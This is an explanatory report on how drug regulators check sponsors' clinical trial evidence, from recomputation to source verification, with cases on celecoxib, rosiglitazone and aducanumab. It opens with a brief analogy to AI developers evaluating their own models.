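# Regulator Reanalysis of Raw Safety Evidence in Drug Review and AI

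## What a regulator can be given, from original records to conclusions

Drug developers usually run the tests that governments use to decide whether to approve their drugs. The developer, called the sponsor in drug law, designs and pays for the study, collects the results, writes the report, and stands to earn a great deal if the drug is approved. Reviewers at a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) can either read the developer's conclusions and judge whether they look sound, or ask for the underlying records and work out the results themselves. Companies that build advanced AI models also test their own products and write their own conclusions, so anyone deciding whether to accept such a model as safe faces the same choice.

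For drugs, the main evidence comes from clinical trials. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of an international standard, defines a clinical trial as an "interventional investigation in human participants" that aims to establish a product's effects, including its harms. In a common design, researchers randomly assign participants to get the drug or a placebo, and neither the participants nor their doctors know which until the end. Statisticians then compare the groups on an endpoint. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a US government glossary, defines an endpoint as a "precisely defined variable" that reflects an outcome of interest. An endpoint's definition typically specifies the type of assessment, its timing and the tool used.

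An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A developer might give a model two hundred computer-security tasks and keep a transcript of each attempt. A person or a program (the grader) decides whether each attempt succeeded. The developer then reports the success rate and a judgement about how much the model would help an attacker. The public usually sees only that report. An outside reader is then like a drug reviewer who has the drug company's tables and text but no data on individual patients.

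### From hospital chart to conclusion

In a hypothetical trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks, the developer enrols 800 people, gives 400 the drug and 400 a placebo, and chooses a heart attack within twelve months as the endpoint. In its report, the developer concludes that the drug halves the risk because, among participants who completed treatment, 18 of 360 on the drug (5%) had a heart attack, compared with 36 of 360 on placebo (10%).

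One participant on the drug, a 61-year-old man, goes to hospital with chest pain in the fourth month. His hospital chart contains a tracing of his heart's electrical activity, blood test results and a doctor's notes. These original documents are called source records, and they already reflect choices about which tests to order and how soon. An investigator at the trial site then fills in a case report form, which covers only the facts that the trial's protocol requires. The tracing is ambiguous, and the investigator writes "chest pain". The Institute of Medicine's *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, calls this sort of interpretation abstraction. In some trials, a panel of specialists separately judges whether each event meets the protocol's definition. This is called adjudication.

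The developer's staff next turn the forms into data. They query entries that look incomplete or inconsistent, and they give each event a standard term so that a computer can count similar events together. This coding can change what an event appears to be. GSK's *Appendix VII*, a set of case narratives from the drug company's trials of the antidepressant paroxetine, gives one patient's event as "Suicidal gesture" in the original wording and "Emotional lability" as the standard term, so anyone who had only the standard terms would have seen a change of mood.

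Drug companies commonly store the collected observations in a format called SDTM. Programmers derive the variables for the analysis from these observations and store them in a second format, ADaM. For the man of 61, a program searches his record for a heart attack, finds chest pain, and sets the endpoint variable to "no". After the data are cleaned, the developer locks the database so that nobody may change the records, and only then merges in the list of who received which treatment (unblinding). The developer waits because someone who knows a patient's group may clean that patient's record differently without meaning to.

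A statistician now reduces 800 records to a handful of numbers. The statistical analysis plan, which the developer should fix before anyone sees results, settles many, but rarely all, of the choices at this step. In *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, Zarin and Tse (2016) work through a cancer trial whose endpoint is the change in tumour size after three months. Somebody has to choose the type of scan, the method for turning an image into a size, how to handle unreadable images, and whether to count people who abandoned treatment. Somebody also has to choose whether to report the average change or the share of patients whose tumours changed by more than a set amount. The protocol may specify some of these choices in advance, but Zarin and Tse suggest that others probably rest on ad hoc expert judgement, and the final dataset obscures some of them.

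The written account comes last, and its length is a poor guide to how much it contains. *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers* (Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche, 2016) used the developer's reports on seven trials of the weight-loss drug orlistat, which came to 8,716 pages with their protocols. Journal articles are far shorter and can omit a lot. *Duty to Warn*, a paper on antidepressants and suicide, cites a comparison covering 142 trials of psychiatric drugs, in which 62.3% of the deaths and 53.3% of the suicides in the companies' own online registries were missing from the corresponding articles. In the invented trial, the phrase "halves the risk" omits that the figure covers only people who finished treatment.

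The meaning of "raw" therefore varies. The Institute of Medicine uses it only for observations at the very start of the chain. EMA used to apply it to structured patient-level data, meaning a separate electronic record for each participant. Its staff have since changed the name, according to a footnote in EMA's *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025). In the broad sense, raw evidence means the records used to compute a summary, in enough detail for someone else to compute it again.

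### Five kinds of check

How much a reviewer can check depends on how far back along the chain the records go.

| Check | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Runs the developer's own analysis again on the developer's data | The final dataset and the developer's programs |
| Reanalysis | Analyses the same data with methods or assumptions of the reviewer's choosing | Data on all participants, with the analysis plan |
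| Readjudication | Judges again, case by case, whether each outcome occurred | Case report forms, narratives, scans, test results |
| Source verification | Compares the submitted data with the original records | Access to hospital charts or system logs |
| Fresh testing | Produces new evidence with the reviewer's own tests | The product itself and, for a drug, new participants |

Recomputation catches errors made between the dataset and the report. Suppose the reviewer reruns the developer's program on the locked database and gets 22 heart attacks in the drug group, but the report lists 18 because a programmer built the table from a copy saved before the last four were added. The correction raises the drug group's rate from 5% to 6.1%. If the counts had matched, the reviewer would have learned only that the developer's calculation is repeatable.

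The rerun program still leaves out the 40 people in each group who stopped treatment early. A reviewer who doubts that choice can reanalyse the data with everyone included. Of the people who stopped early, 10 of the 40 on the drug had heart attacks, against 4 of the 40 on the placebo, so the totals become 32 of 400 (8%) for the drug and 40 of 400 (10%) for the placebo. The developer can argue that people who do not take a drug cannot benefit from it, but if the drug made people feel ill enough to stop, leaving them out hides a harm.

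Reanalysis cannot find the heart attack of the man of 61, because every dataset lists him under chest pain. In a readjudication, a cardiologist rereads the tracings and blood tests without knowing who received which treatment, and decides that he and five others on the drug did have heart attacks under the protocol's definition. The count becomes 38 against 40. Zarin and Tse discuss a real example, Study 329, which tested paroxetine in 275 young people with depression. The original 2001 article implied that the drug was safe and effective. A later team obtained the case report forms for 34% of the participants, moved some events from labels such as "mood lability" to "suicidality", and concluded that the trial had shown neither safety nor efficacy. The team could not have done this with the coded dataset alone. Zarin and Tse add that public registration of trials and their summary results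 might have dealt with many of the other complaints about Study 329, so the case supports access to the forms for a fairly specific purpose, which is checking how events were labelled.

Forms can be incomplete too. An inspector compares them with the hospitals' admission records and finds six more heart attacks that one site never entered on any form, all among people on the drug. The count is now 44 of 400 people on the drug (11%) against 40 of 400 in the comparison group (10%), so the apparent benefit has disappeared. Inspectors cannot visit every site, but the shallower checks can help choose which ones to inspect. EMA plans to use patient-level data this way in some reviews, and the Institute of Medicine cites frauds that were discovered after statisticians noticed anomalies in a dataset and audited the records behind it.

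A trial can mislead even when its records are true and complete. If the developer enrolled nobody over 75 and the drug is dangerous at that age, only a new trial in older people will reveal the danger. Chance also limits what the records can show. With 44 heart attacks against 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in risk of about three percentage points to a rise of about five, and rereading the same 800 files will not narrow it. A new trial can contradict the first without explaining its result, because the two may have differed in their patients or doses, or only by chance.

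There is a serious case against routinely examining the earliest records. The Institute of Medicine concluded that sharing them would be "overly burdensome and impractical" for most trials because the files are large, they contain sensitive personal information, and most later analyses do not need them. Its committee thought the money might do more good in quality control during the trial, with audits of the original records when someone has a particular reason for doubt. But the committee was mainly considering what to share with outside researchers, and a regulator with powers of inspection is better placed to handle confidential files. A more serious problem with waiting for a reason to audit is that some errors leave no sign in the final dataset, as in the case of the man of 61.

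### Honest error, arguable choice and deception

The faults in the invented trial differ in kind as well as in depth. The outdated table was an honest error. Leaving out people who stopped treatment was a choice that competent statisticians might defend or reject. Leaving out the six heart attacks would have been deception if the site had done it on purpose. US rules for federally supported research draw a similar line. The US health department's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but excludes "honest error or differences of opinion", as quoted in the newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024).

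Honest errors are the easiest to find because nobody has tried to hide them. A regulator can use recomputation and reanalysis to find many of those that arise after data entry, but needs the forms or the charts to find earlier ones.

When a choice is arguable, there may be no right answer. Reanalysis can show how far the conclusion depends on that choice, which is often what a regulator most needs to know. But the reviewer's alternative is also a choice, and the Institute of Medicine warns about people who run many analyses on a complex dataset without allowing for chance. If a drug has no effect and a reviewer runs twenty independent comparisons, for example in different subgroups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

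How well a check detects deception depends on where in the chain the deception occurred. Reanalysis exposes a misleading choice of table, and readjudication can expose events that someone deliberately filed under a milder name. If a careful forger invents patients, the data recompute perfectly and the forms agree with the data, so the reviewer has to ask the hospital whether those patients exist. The audit trail, a log of who entered or changed each item and when, helps detect later tampering. If the forger also controls the hospital's records, source verification may also fail, and the remaining safeguard is a new test run by someone else. Patient-level data from one trial also doesn't reveal that a company has withheld another, which is why Zarin and Tse argue for a public register of all trials.

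None of these checks establishes intent. An exhausted nurse and a dishonest investigator can leave the same six gaps in the forms, and the term "Emotional lability" does not show why someone chose it.

### Who receives patient-level data

Regulators differ in how much of this they can do when an application arrives. The FDA and its Japanese counterpart, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), both require standardised electronic trial data with new drug applications (Komiyama, Awaji and colleagues, 2020, *Standardization of Clinical Trial Data in Japanese Pharmaceutical Companies*). An older FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes much of the review as trying to confirm the sponsor's conclusion, often by reanalysis and sometimes with the reviewer's own decision about which patients to count. In Japan, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Notification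 on Handling of Submission of Electronic Study Data* (2022) asks for SDTM and ADaM datasets and the analysis programs, so that the PMDA can run its own analyses. That package is enough for recomputation and reanalysis, but it does not include hospital charts. EMA has mostly worked from summaries and reports. According to its *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, applicants send aggregated results or lists of individual patients in PDF files, a format that hinders analysis. EMA can demand structured data, and it has run a voluntary pilot since 2022. It had selected thirteen applications for the pilot by December 2025, according to its *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026).

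## How the FDA reruns a drug company's analyses

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States applies to the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), where a team of specialists works on the application together. Clinical reviewers, many of them doctors, judge what the trials mean for patients, and statistical reviewers judge whether the numbers support the company's claims. Since 2019, a group of statistical analysts at CDER has helped the statistical reviewers with computing and programming. Clinical data scientists now also help review teams handle the data.

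### What the company files

The company sends each trial's data in two versions, SDTM for the collected observations and ADaM for the variables used in the analysis. The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025), a manual for drug companies, explains that the agency needs the ADaM files to understand, patient by patient, how the company produced the analyses in its report.

The data come with a definition file, define.xml, which lists the variables and how the company derived them. Two reviewer's guides, one for each version of the data, describe anything unusual about the files. The company should also send the source code that produced the ADaM datasets, tables and figures for its main efficacy analyses.

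The standard data formats are meant to let a reviewer trace a number back to its origin. A reviewer who reads "60 responders" in a table should be able to find those 60 patients in the analysis data (ADaM), then the visits in the collected data (SDTM) that made them responders, then the fields on the case report form where an investigator entered the findings. The FDA warns that a review may be compromised if the reviewer cannot follow this trail. Its reviewers have had particular trouble with older trials whose data the company converted to the standard formats afterwards. Some companies convert the collected data to SDTM and, separately, the analysis data to ADaM. Because these companies never derived the ADaM variables from the SDTM records, a reviewer may be unable to do so either.

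The standards include no format for the adjudication panel's judgements. The FDA advises companies to discuss their approach with the reviewers beforehand, and to label the judgements so that nobody confuses them with the data as first collected.

Section 745A(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the legal basis for the formats. It requires companies to use the FDA's listed data standards from 24 months after the agency issues final guidance (Chen and Hussong, 2019, *FDA View*). The FDA issued the guidance in December 2014, so the requirement applies to trials that began after 17 December 2016 and that a company submits in an application for approval. The conformance guide is not binding, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

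Companies must send datasets in an old file format, version 5 of a transport format from the software firm SAS, which limits variable names to eight characters. In 2025 the FDA tried a newer format, Dataset-JSON, on eight studies from volunteer companies. The FDA found no advantage over the existing process and thought that switching too early could slow its reviewers down, according to its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026).

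### Automated checks on arrival

Before any reviewer opens a submission, a computer checks that it contains the required files: a trial summary dataset with the study's start date, a demographics dataset, a patient-level analysis dataset and a definition file, all correctly labelled. When the FDA first counted failures of two of the main rules, Chen and Hussong report, 1,032 of 3,221 submissions with study data failed (32.0%). In 2018, 624 of 2,895 failed (21.6%). The agency did not start rejecting submissions on these grounds until 15 September 2021, according to the FDA's *Study Data Technical Rejection Criteria* (2022). A rejected submission does not enter the electronic document rooms that reviewers use.

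Many of the failures are clerical. In the first six months of enforcement, 228 non-clinical studies, such as animal toxicity tests, failed the start-date rule, and 163 of them lacked the trial summary file. The FDA can also refuse to file an application whose study data do not meet the required standards, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA Offers Technical Rejection Criteria for Study Data*.

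Passing these checks is weak evidence that the data are good, because a dataset with the wrong number of heart attacks passes as easily as a correct one. The FDA's *Assessment of the Impact of Electronic Submissions and Data Standards*, an independent study by the consultancy Booz Allen with data up to 2016, similarly noted that a submission could meet the rejection criteria and still lack information that reviewers needed.

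### Reproducing the main result

Statistical analysts and reviewers then try to reproduce the company's results. In the 2023 talk *Experiences of CDER Statistical Analysts with NDA/BLA reviews*, Sun, one of the analysts, says the analysts check data quality, replicate the company's results, run further analyses as needed and draft questions to the company. They usually start with the reviewer's guides, which explain how the rest of the package fits together.

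Many problems at this stage are mundane. Sun describes submissions in which the company did not explain how it calculated derived variables, so analysts had to ask for the original data. Some companies leave out macros, the reusable pieces of code that their programs call. Others put every analysis into a single program, or use so many layers of macros to produce one table that an analyst cannot find the calculation. In one case the FDA asked a company to explain step by step how it had calculated patients' average weekly dose, and to provide simplified code that used no macros and read only the submitted datasets.

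A company may also write the same patient's number with extra zeros in one dataset and without them in another, so the computer treats one person as two. The FDA says incorrect patient identifiers are a common error that often forces companies to resubmit their data.

These difficulties affect how much analysts can conclude from a successful replication. They test the company's programming when they rebuild a result from the SDTM data using only the written plan, but if they run simplified code that the company wrote for them, they confirm only that the code produces the number.

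Reviewers have considerable freedom in what they do next. Under the FDA's *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005), an older internal procedure, the statistical reviewer listed all relevant studies, chose some for full review and briefly explained the choice. Reviewers could use their own statistical methods alongside the company's, and had to explain any conclusion that differed. They were told to look for problems such as a main endpoint that changed during the trial, a high dropout rate or a poor method of filling in missing values. They could not recommend approval or rejection because that was outside the scope of a statistical review.

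Clinical reviewers can also reanalyse data, for instance in a group of patients that the company did not analyse separately. The old handbook page *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?* says that if the result differs from the company's, the clinical reviewer will probably send it to the statistical reviewer and ask for a statistical reanalysis.

The official accounts are vague about how much reviewers rerun and how much they only read. The handbook describes reanalysis only as likely, and the 2005 template implies that some studies received less than a full statistical review. In the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), a record of a workshop, the FDA official Jay Siegel explained that reviewers concentrated on the trials and endpoints that mattered most to the decision, and looked harder when a trial was not blinded. He also said that deadlines and workload could significantly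 affect how much they checked. He said that clinical and statistical reviewers frequently spent half or more of their time on an application assessing the validity of the data "in the broad sense". That includes checking whether sites followed the protocol, so the figure does not show how much time went to reanalysis. None of these accounts gives the share of trials or tables that reviewers recompute. They support the view that replicating important results is ordinary work at the FDA, but not that the agency reruns everything.

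### Five missing visits: an invented example

Suppose a company tests a drug for a skin disease in 200 patients, giving 100 the drug and 100 a control treatment. The main endpoint is whether a patient's skin has cleared by week 12. The company reports that skin cleared in 60 patients on the drug and 45 on the control, with a p-value of about 0.03. This means that if the drug made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

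An analyst runs the company's program on the ADaM data and gets 60, 45 and 0.03. The recomputation has succeeded.

The analyst then compares the ADaM data with the SDTM record of visits. The FDA prefers companies to list every scheduled visit there, including those that never took place. Five patients on the drug missed the week-12 visit, but nobody on the control treatment did. The ADaM dataset counts all five as responders because, according to the definition file, the company used their results from week 8, when their skin was clear.

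The statistical reviewer now runs a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the comparison under different assumptions about those five people. The p-values below come from a standard two-sided test of two proportions.

| Treatment of the five patients | Responders on drug | Responders on control | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five responded (the company's analysis) | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 15 points | 0.03 |
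| Four responded | 59 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 14 points | 0.048 |
| Three responded | 58 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 13 points | 0.07 |
| Left out of the analysis | 55 of 95 | 45 of 100 | 13 points | 0.07 |
| None responded | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 10 points | 0.16 |

The p-value stays below 0.05 only if at least four of the five absent patients had clear skin at week 12, which is a fragile basis for approving a drug. But the reviewer has not shown that the drug fails, since patients on it did better in every row. Even if all five are counted as non-responders, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the control to about 24 in favour of the drug, so a useful benefit remains quite possible.

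The right conclusion depends partly on the statistical analysis plan. If the plan was to count missing patients as non-responders, the company broke its own rule, and 0.16 is the result of the planned analysis. If the plan was to use each patient's last available visit, the company followed it, and the reviewer has to argue that the rule was bad. The reason for each absence also matters. A patient who moved to another city may still have had clear skin, but one who quit because the disease had returned almost certainly did not. The reviewer can look for the reasons in the data and ask the company for any that are missing.

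Without patient-level data, the reviewer would have seen only "60 of 100" and perhaps a footnote about missing values. Whether the reviewer raised the question would then have depended on how candid the company was in that footnote.

### Safety data

Clinical reviewers do much of the safety analysis. Under the 2005 template, a statistical reviewer could refer to the medical officer's review when a study needed no detailed statistics on safety. Standard software suits safety data better than efficacy data because most trials record side effects and laboratory results in a similar way, while the measure of benefit depends on the disease. Booz Allen found that reviewers had many ready-made outputs for safety and fewer for efficacy. Through a CDER service called JumpStart, reviewers learn early whether the data are fit for use and receive a set of standard exploratory analyses.

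Counting events still requires the company and the FDA to agree on when a side effect counts as emerging during treatment. One definition covers anything after the first dose, and another stops some days after the last dose. A stroke two months after a patient stopped the drug would count under the first definition but might not under the second. The FDA also asks for all laboratory results, including those from unscheduled visits. A patient who suddenly feels ill is likely to have blood taken between appointments, and a table of scheduled visits would omit those results.

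Some of the work is closer to readjudication. The FDA officials at the Institute of Medicine workshop said reviewers go patient by patient through deaths, other serious events and side effects that led people to leave a trial, and question judgements such as the cause of death. Missing details make this harder, and the FDA complains that companies often mark an event as serious without saying whether the patient died, went to hospital or was left disabled, even when the case report form includes this information.

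Reviewers seem to value standardised data. In Booz Allen's survey, 87% of primary clinical reviewers agreed that such data were better suited to review. This figure measures users' opinions, not how many errors they caught because the data were standardised.

### Questions to the company and visits to trial sites

When reviewers cannot resolve a question from the files, they send the company an information request. In Booz Allen's analysis, 79% of these requests went out within the first 60 days of a review, and about half of those early requests dealt at least partly with the fitness of the data. Asking early gives the company time to answer and the reviewers time to rerun the analysis.

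The same data help the FDA choose which trial sites to inspect. Companies submit a dataset of protocol deviations, such as enrolling an ineligible patient or missing a required test, and reviewers compare the pattern across sites. In the 1990s the agency also favoured sites that contributed most to the drug's apparent benefit or enrolled the most patients. This is a sensible way to use a small number of inspections, but the results cannot be generalised to all sites because the agency did not choose the inspected sites at random.

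The inspectors verify the source records. For 37 new drugs approved in 1997, they visited 180 US sites, between two and thirteen for each application. They gave three sites the most serious rating. The investigator at one of these had broken the blinding mid-study and kept treatment records dated before the staff member concerned had started work there. A large application could involve scores of sites, and David Lepay, who ran the inspection division, told the workshop it was not clear that the FDA was inspecting enough of them to ensure public confidence.

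If an inspection finds problems at only one site, reviewers ask whether the study's results still hold without that site's patients. With patient-level data, they can check this by excluding those patients and repeating the analysis.

### What the public sees

The FDA publishes an account of its review when it approves a new drug. Federal law requires the account to summarize each discipline's conclusions, note disagreements with the company and within the review team, and explain how they were resolved. Once a scientific review is final, neither managers nor the reviewer may alter it.

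For many new drugs, CDER now combines the specialists' work in one integrated review, with an executive summary, a joint assessment of the main issues and a section of additional analyses. The FDA held a workshop on this format in October 2020, and some outside participants worried that it might lose information. They pointed out that a reviewer who doubted a company's explanation for missing data might never lodge a formal dissent, so the doubt could go unrecorded. In the invented trial, that doubt would be the reviewer's most important finding. Participants also objected to redactions in unexpected places, such as the summary of clinical studies, and to passages copied from company submissions.

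It is also hard to tell reliably from the published reviews how often the FDA and a company get the same answer. Under the 2005 template, statistical reviewers did not need to discuss in detail the issues on which they and the company broadly agreed. They may therefore have spent several pages on a rerun that did not match the company's result and barely mentioned one that did.

### Fees, time and staff

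In the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to file an application that requires clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That is 1.7% less than the year before. The fee doesn't reflect what a review costs, let alone a reanalysis. The FDA sets application fees to bring in 20% of the programme's total fee revenue, and annual charges for drugs already approved bring in the other 80%, according to a Federal Register notice for the previous year. The programme's base revenue for 2027 is about $1.5 billion before adjustments, and it funds much more than statistical work.

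The same programme, which runs until September 2027, also sets goals for review times. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months of the filing date, which is 60 days after the application arrives. For priority applications, the goal is six months. The FDA has to fit the reanalysis into this period alongside inspections, the manufacturing review and negotiations over the drug's label, and the goals include no specific number of weeks for it.

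The size of the statistical staff is harder to establish. Sun describes an Office of Biostatistics with ten divisions, nine of statistical reviewers and one of analysts, but gives no headcount. Even an exact headcount would not show how much staff time reanalysis takes, because the same statisticians do other work, including judging whether a trial's design and endpoints were suitable.

Of the checks described here, only inspections have a separate price. In the late 1990s, a visit to a US investigator took an average of 70 hours, including preparation and the written report, and cost $7,350. A foreign visit took 91 hours and cost $9,400. These costs cover source verification at a single site, not the statistical work at headquarters.

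## Cases in which FDA reviewers read the data differently

The public seldom hears about it when a reanalysis confirms a company's result, but three disputed reviews are much better documented. For the painkiller celecoxib, the FDA had several months of data that a journal article left out. For the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, an FDA doctor reread patients' records and alleged that events had been mishandled, and an outside team then judged the events again. For the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, FDA statisticians and clinicians reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

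### Celecoxib: the later months of a trial

Celecoxib, sold as Celebrex, treats arthritis. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and diclofenac can cause stomach ulcers. The manufacturer, G.D. Searle, hoped to show that celecoxib was gentler and wanted the FDA to change the stomach warning on its label. In the Celecoxib Long-Term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS), Searle randomly assigned 8,059 patients to celecoxib, ibuprofen or diclofenac. Patients on celecoxib took two to four times the labelled dose and the others took ordinary doses, which made it harder to show an advantage for celecoxib. The main endpoint was a serious complication in the upper gut, meaning bleeding, perforation or obstruction.

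The medical journal JAMA published the results in September 2000. Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Celecoxib (Celebrex®) Long-Term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS)*, a summary of the article, describes a six-month trial, but some patients had taken their drugs for more than a year. Searle had sent the FDA the longer data in June, and trade press coverage at the time, such as Pink Sheet's *Pharmacia/Pfizer Celebrex*, noted that they showed no significant difference on the main endpoint. The company had not hidden the later months from the regulator, but doctors who relied on the journal missed them.

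Witter (2000), the FDA medical officer on the case, gave the results for both periods in *Medical Officer Review*. The table shows how many patients had a serious complication.

| Patients and period | Celecoxib | Diclofenac | Ibuprofen | p, celecoxib against the other two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, first six months | 11 of 3,987 | 9 of 1,996 | 11 of 1,985 | 0.092 |
| Everyone, whole trial | 17 of 3,987 | 10 of 1,996 | 11 of 1,985 | 0.450 |
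| No aspirin, first six months | 5 of 3,154 | 4 of 1,567 | 10 of 1,602 | 0.037 |
| No aspirin, whole trial | 8 of 3,105 | 4 of 1,551 | 10 of 1,573 | 0.185 |

The two comparison groups combined were almost the same size as the celecoxib group. At six months, the celecoxib group had 11 complications and the comparison groups had 20. By the end of the trial, the counts were 17 and 21. The only significant difference in the table was at six months among patients who took no aspirin, and it was not significant over the whole trial. Witter pointed out that Searle had not defined this comparison in advance. Nearly all these figures were in Searle's submission of more than 24,000 pages, so the FDA's advantage came mostly from having data from the whole trial, and much less from its own calculations.

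Searle argued that the later months were misleading. More patients had quit diclofenac than celecoxib because of stomach symptoms (9.6% against 7.5%), and patients with such symptoms were more likely to develop a complication. If the most vulnerable patients had already left the diclofenac group, those who remained would have few complications. This is plausible, since only 57% of the patients who started treatment in the trial completed six months. Searle estimated how many complications the patients who quit would have had, and after this adjustment celecoxib did significantly better than diclofenac over the whole trial (p = 0.044).

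Witter checked the argument by rereading the case summaries. Searle had counted only moderate or severe stomach symptoms, and found them in 5 of the 17 celecoxib patients with complications. Witter included mild symptoms, which raised the count to 12. On that count, symptoms were a warning sign in the celecoxib group too, so early departures would have removed future complications from every group. But Witter added patients with mild symptoms to the complications and not to the total number of people with symptoms, which exaggerates the risk that symptoms carry. The ibuprofen group is harder for Searle to explain. Its patients quit over stomach symptoms at the same rate as celecoxib patients, yet it had no further complications after six months.

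Witter concluded that celecoxib never beat the older drugs on the main endpoint, although the trend favoured it. When the endpoint also included ulcers without complications, celecoxib did better than ibuprofen but never better than diclofenac. The label kept its stomach warning. Label text reproduced by NDCList gives nine-month ulcer rates from CLASS of 0.78% overall and 2.19% among patients on low-dose aspirin.

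The full data still left some safety questions unanswered. Witter found no sign of a large effect on deaths from heart disease, but could not exclude a smaller effect on the heart. Senior FDA officials later concluded that celecoxib and two related drugs raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events compared with placebo (Jenkins and Seligman, in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*). Reanalyzing CLASS could not have produced that comparison because the trial had no placebo group.

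### Rosiglitazone: judging the events again

Rosiglitazone, sold by GSK as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. After the cardiologist Steve Nissen pooled earlier trials and raised the possibility that it caused heart attacks, much depended on RECORD, a GSK trial with 4,447 patients. RECORD was a noninferiority trial, designed to show that rosiglitazone was not unacceptably worse than the alternative. It was open-label, so patients and doctors knew which drugs each patient was taking. The results, first reported in 2009, showed no overall increase in cardiovascular risk.

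The FDA then reexamined and audited the trial's primary data. Thomas Marciniak, a medical team leader at the agency, reviewed 549 case report forms from 56 sites and found a major problem in about one in four, according to Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested*. At a public meeting in July 2010, he alleged biased mishandling of cardiovascular events and suggested that patients had suffered more heart attacks than the trial reported (Healio (2010)). GSK rejected a related charge that it had removed "silent" (symptomless) heart attacks, saying they had never been an endpoint.

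The effect of a one-in-four error rate depends on how the errors are divided between the two groups. If staff missed heart attacks mostly among patients on rosiglitazone, the drug would look safer than it was. Errors spread evenly across both groups do less damage, but they still matter here because wrongly labelled events tend to make the groups look alike, which helps the company in a noninferiority trial.

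The outside advisers also disagreed. Of the panel's 33 members, 12 voted to withdraw rosiglitazone, 10 to restrict its sale and strengthen the warnings, 7 only to strengthen the warnings, and 3 to change nothing (ACP's *FDA panel divided on rosiglitazone* (2010)). The FDA restricted the drug that year. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that the agency asked GSK to obtain an independent analysis of the RECORD trial because FDA leaders had generally backed the trial while staff scientists called it unreliable.

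Specialists at the Duke Clinical Research Institute judged the events again without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and found no significant increase in cardiovascular risk, in line with the original analysis (BioCentury's *Re-adjudication replays RECORD results* (2013)). Preston Dunnmon, an FDA medical reviewer, said that Duke had found only a few additional events, which did not change the result. He saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the outcomes, according to MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data*. Another FDA doctor, Karen Mahoney, said that Marciniak had presented his 2010 work as a blinded review when it was not (BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013)).

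Marciniak did not accept the new result. He said GSK might not have given Duke complete data, and that the FDA should have sent Duke the records itself (BioCentury, *FDA defends RECORD data*, 2013). NEJM (2013) carried a similar objection that court cases gave GSK a strong incentive to shape the data it supplied.

Duke's blinded judgement deserves more weight than Marciniak's on the files that both sides could read. A reviewer who suspects bias and knows who took the drug may see bias in ambiguous cases. But blinding the specialists in 2013 could not remove any bias that the open-label design had already introduced. If a doctor who trusted rosiglitazone had dismissed a patient's chest pain years earlier, there might have been no file for Duke to judge. Dunnmon's own conclusions did not address the effect of the open-label design. To test Marciniak's remaining complaint, someone would have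 had to compare the files with hospital records.

Thirteen advisers voted in June 2013 to modify the restrictions on rosiglitazone, 7 to remove them, 5 to keep them and 1 to withdraw the drug (Healio (2013)). The FDA then lifted the restrictions. By then hardly anyone was taking the drug, and most experts thought the decision made little difference, according to AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions but Most Find Action Moot*.

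### Aducanumab: one set of numbers, opposite conclusions

Aducanumab, sold by Biogen as Aduhelm, reduces amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in a total of 3,285 patients in two trials, Study 301 (ENGAGE) and Study 302 (EMERGE). Dunn (2021), a memo by the head of the FDA's neurology reviewers, describes the trial designs as identical. Each trial compared low and high doses with placebo over 18 months in people with early symptoms.

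Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis of data up to December 2018 suggested they would fail. With the later data included, patients in Study 302 declined significantly more slowly on the drug, but Study 301 was still negative.

Biogen attributed the difference between the two trials' results to dosing. It had raised the maximum dose for carriers of a risk gene partway through the trials, so patients in Study 301 had received less of the effective dose overall. In its analysis, the Study 301 patients who had received the most seemed to respond much as patients in Study 302 had (Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*). The FDA's clinical review treated Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug worked, but Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing"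 and called for another trial (RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*).

The reviewers also disagreed about whether an unusually steep decline in the placebo group had produced the benefit in Study 302, and whether side effects had revealed who was on the drug. But their main dispute was over what to do when identical trials conflict. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a falsely positive result in each of two trials, the chance that both succeed is 0.0625%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 4.9%, almost eighty times as high. Anyone who relies on the successful trial therefore needs a convincing reason to set the other aside. The dose was a reasonable candidate, but Biogen identified the favourable group after seeing the results, so testing that explanation required a new trial.

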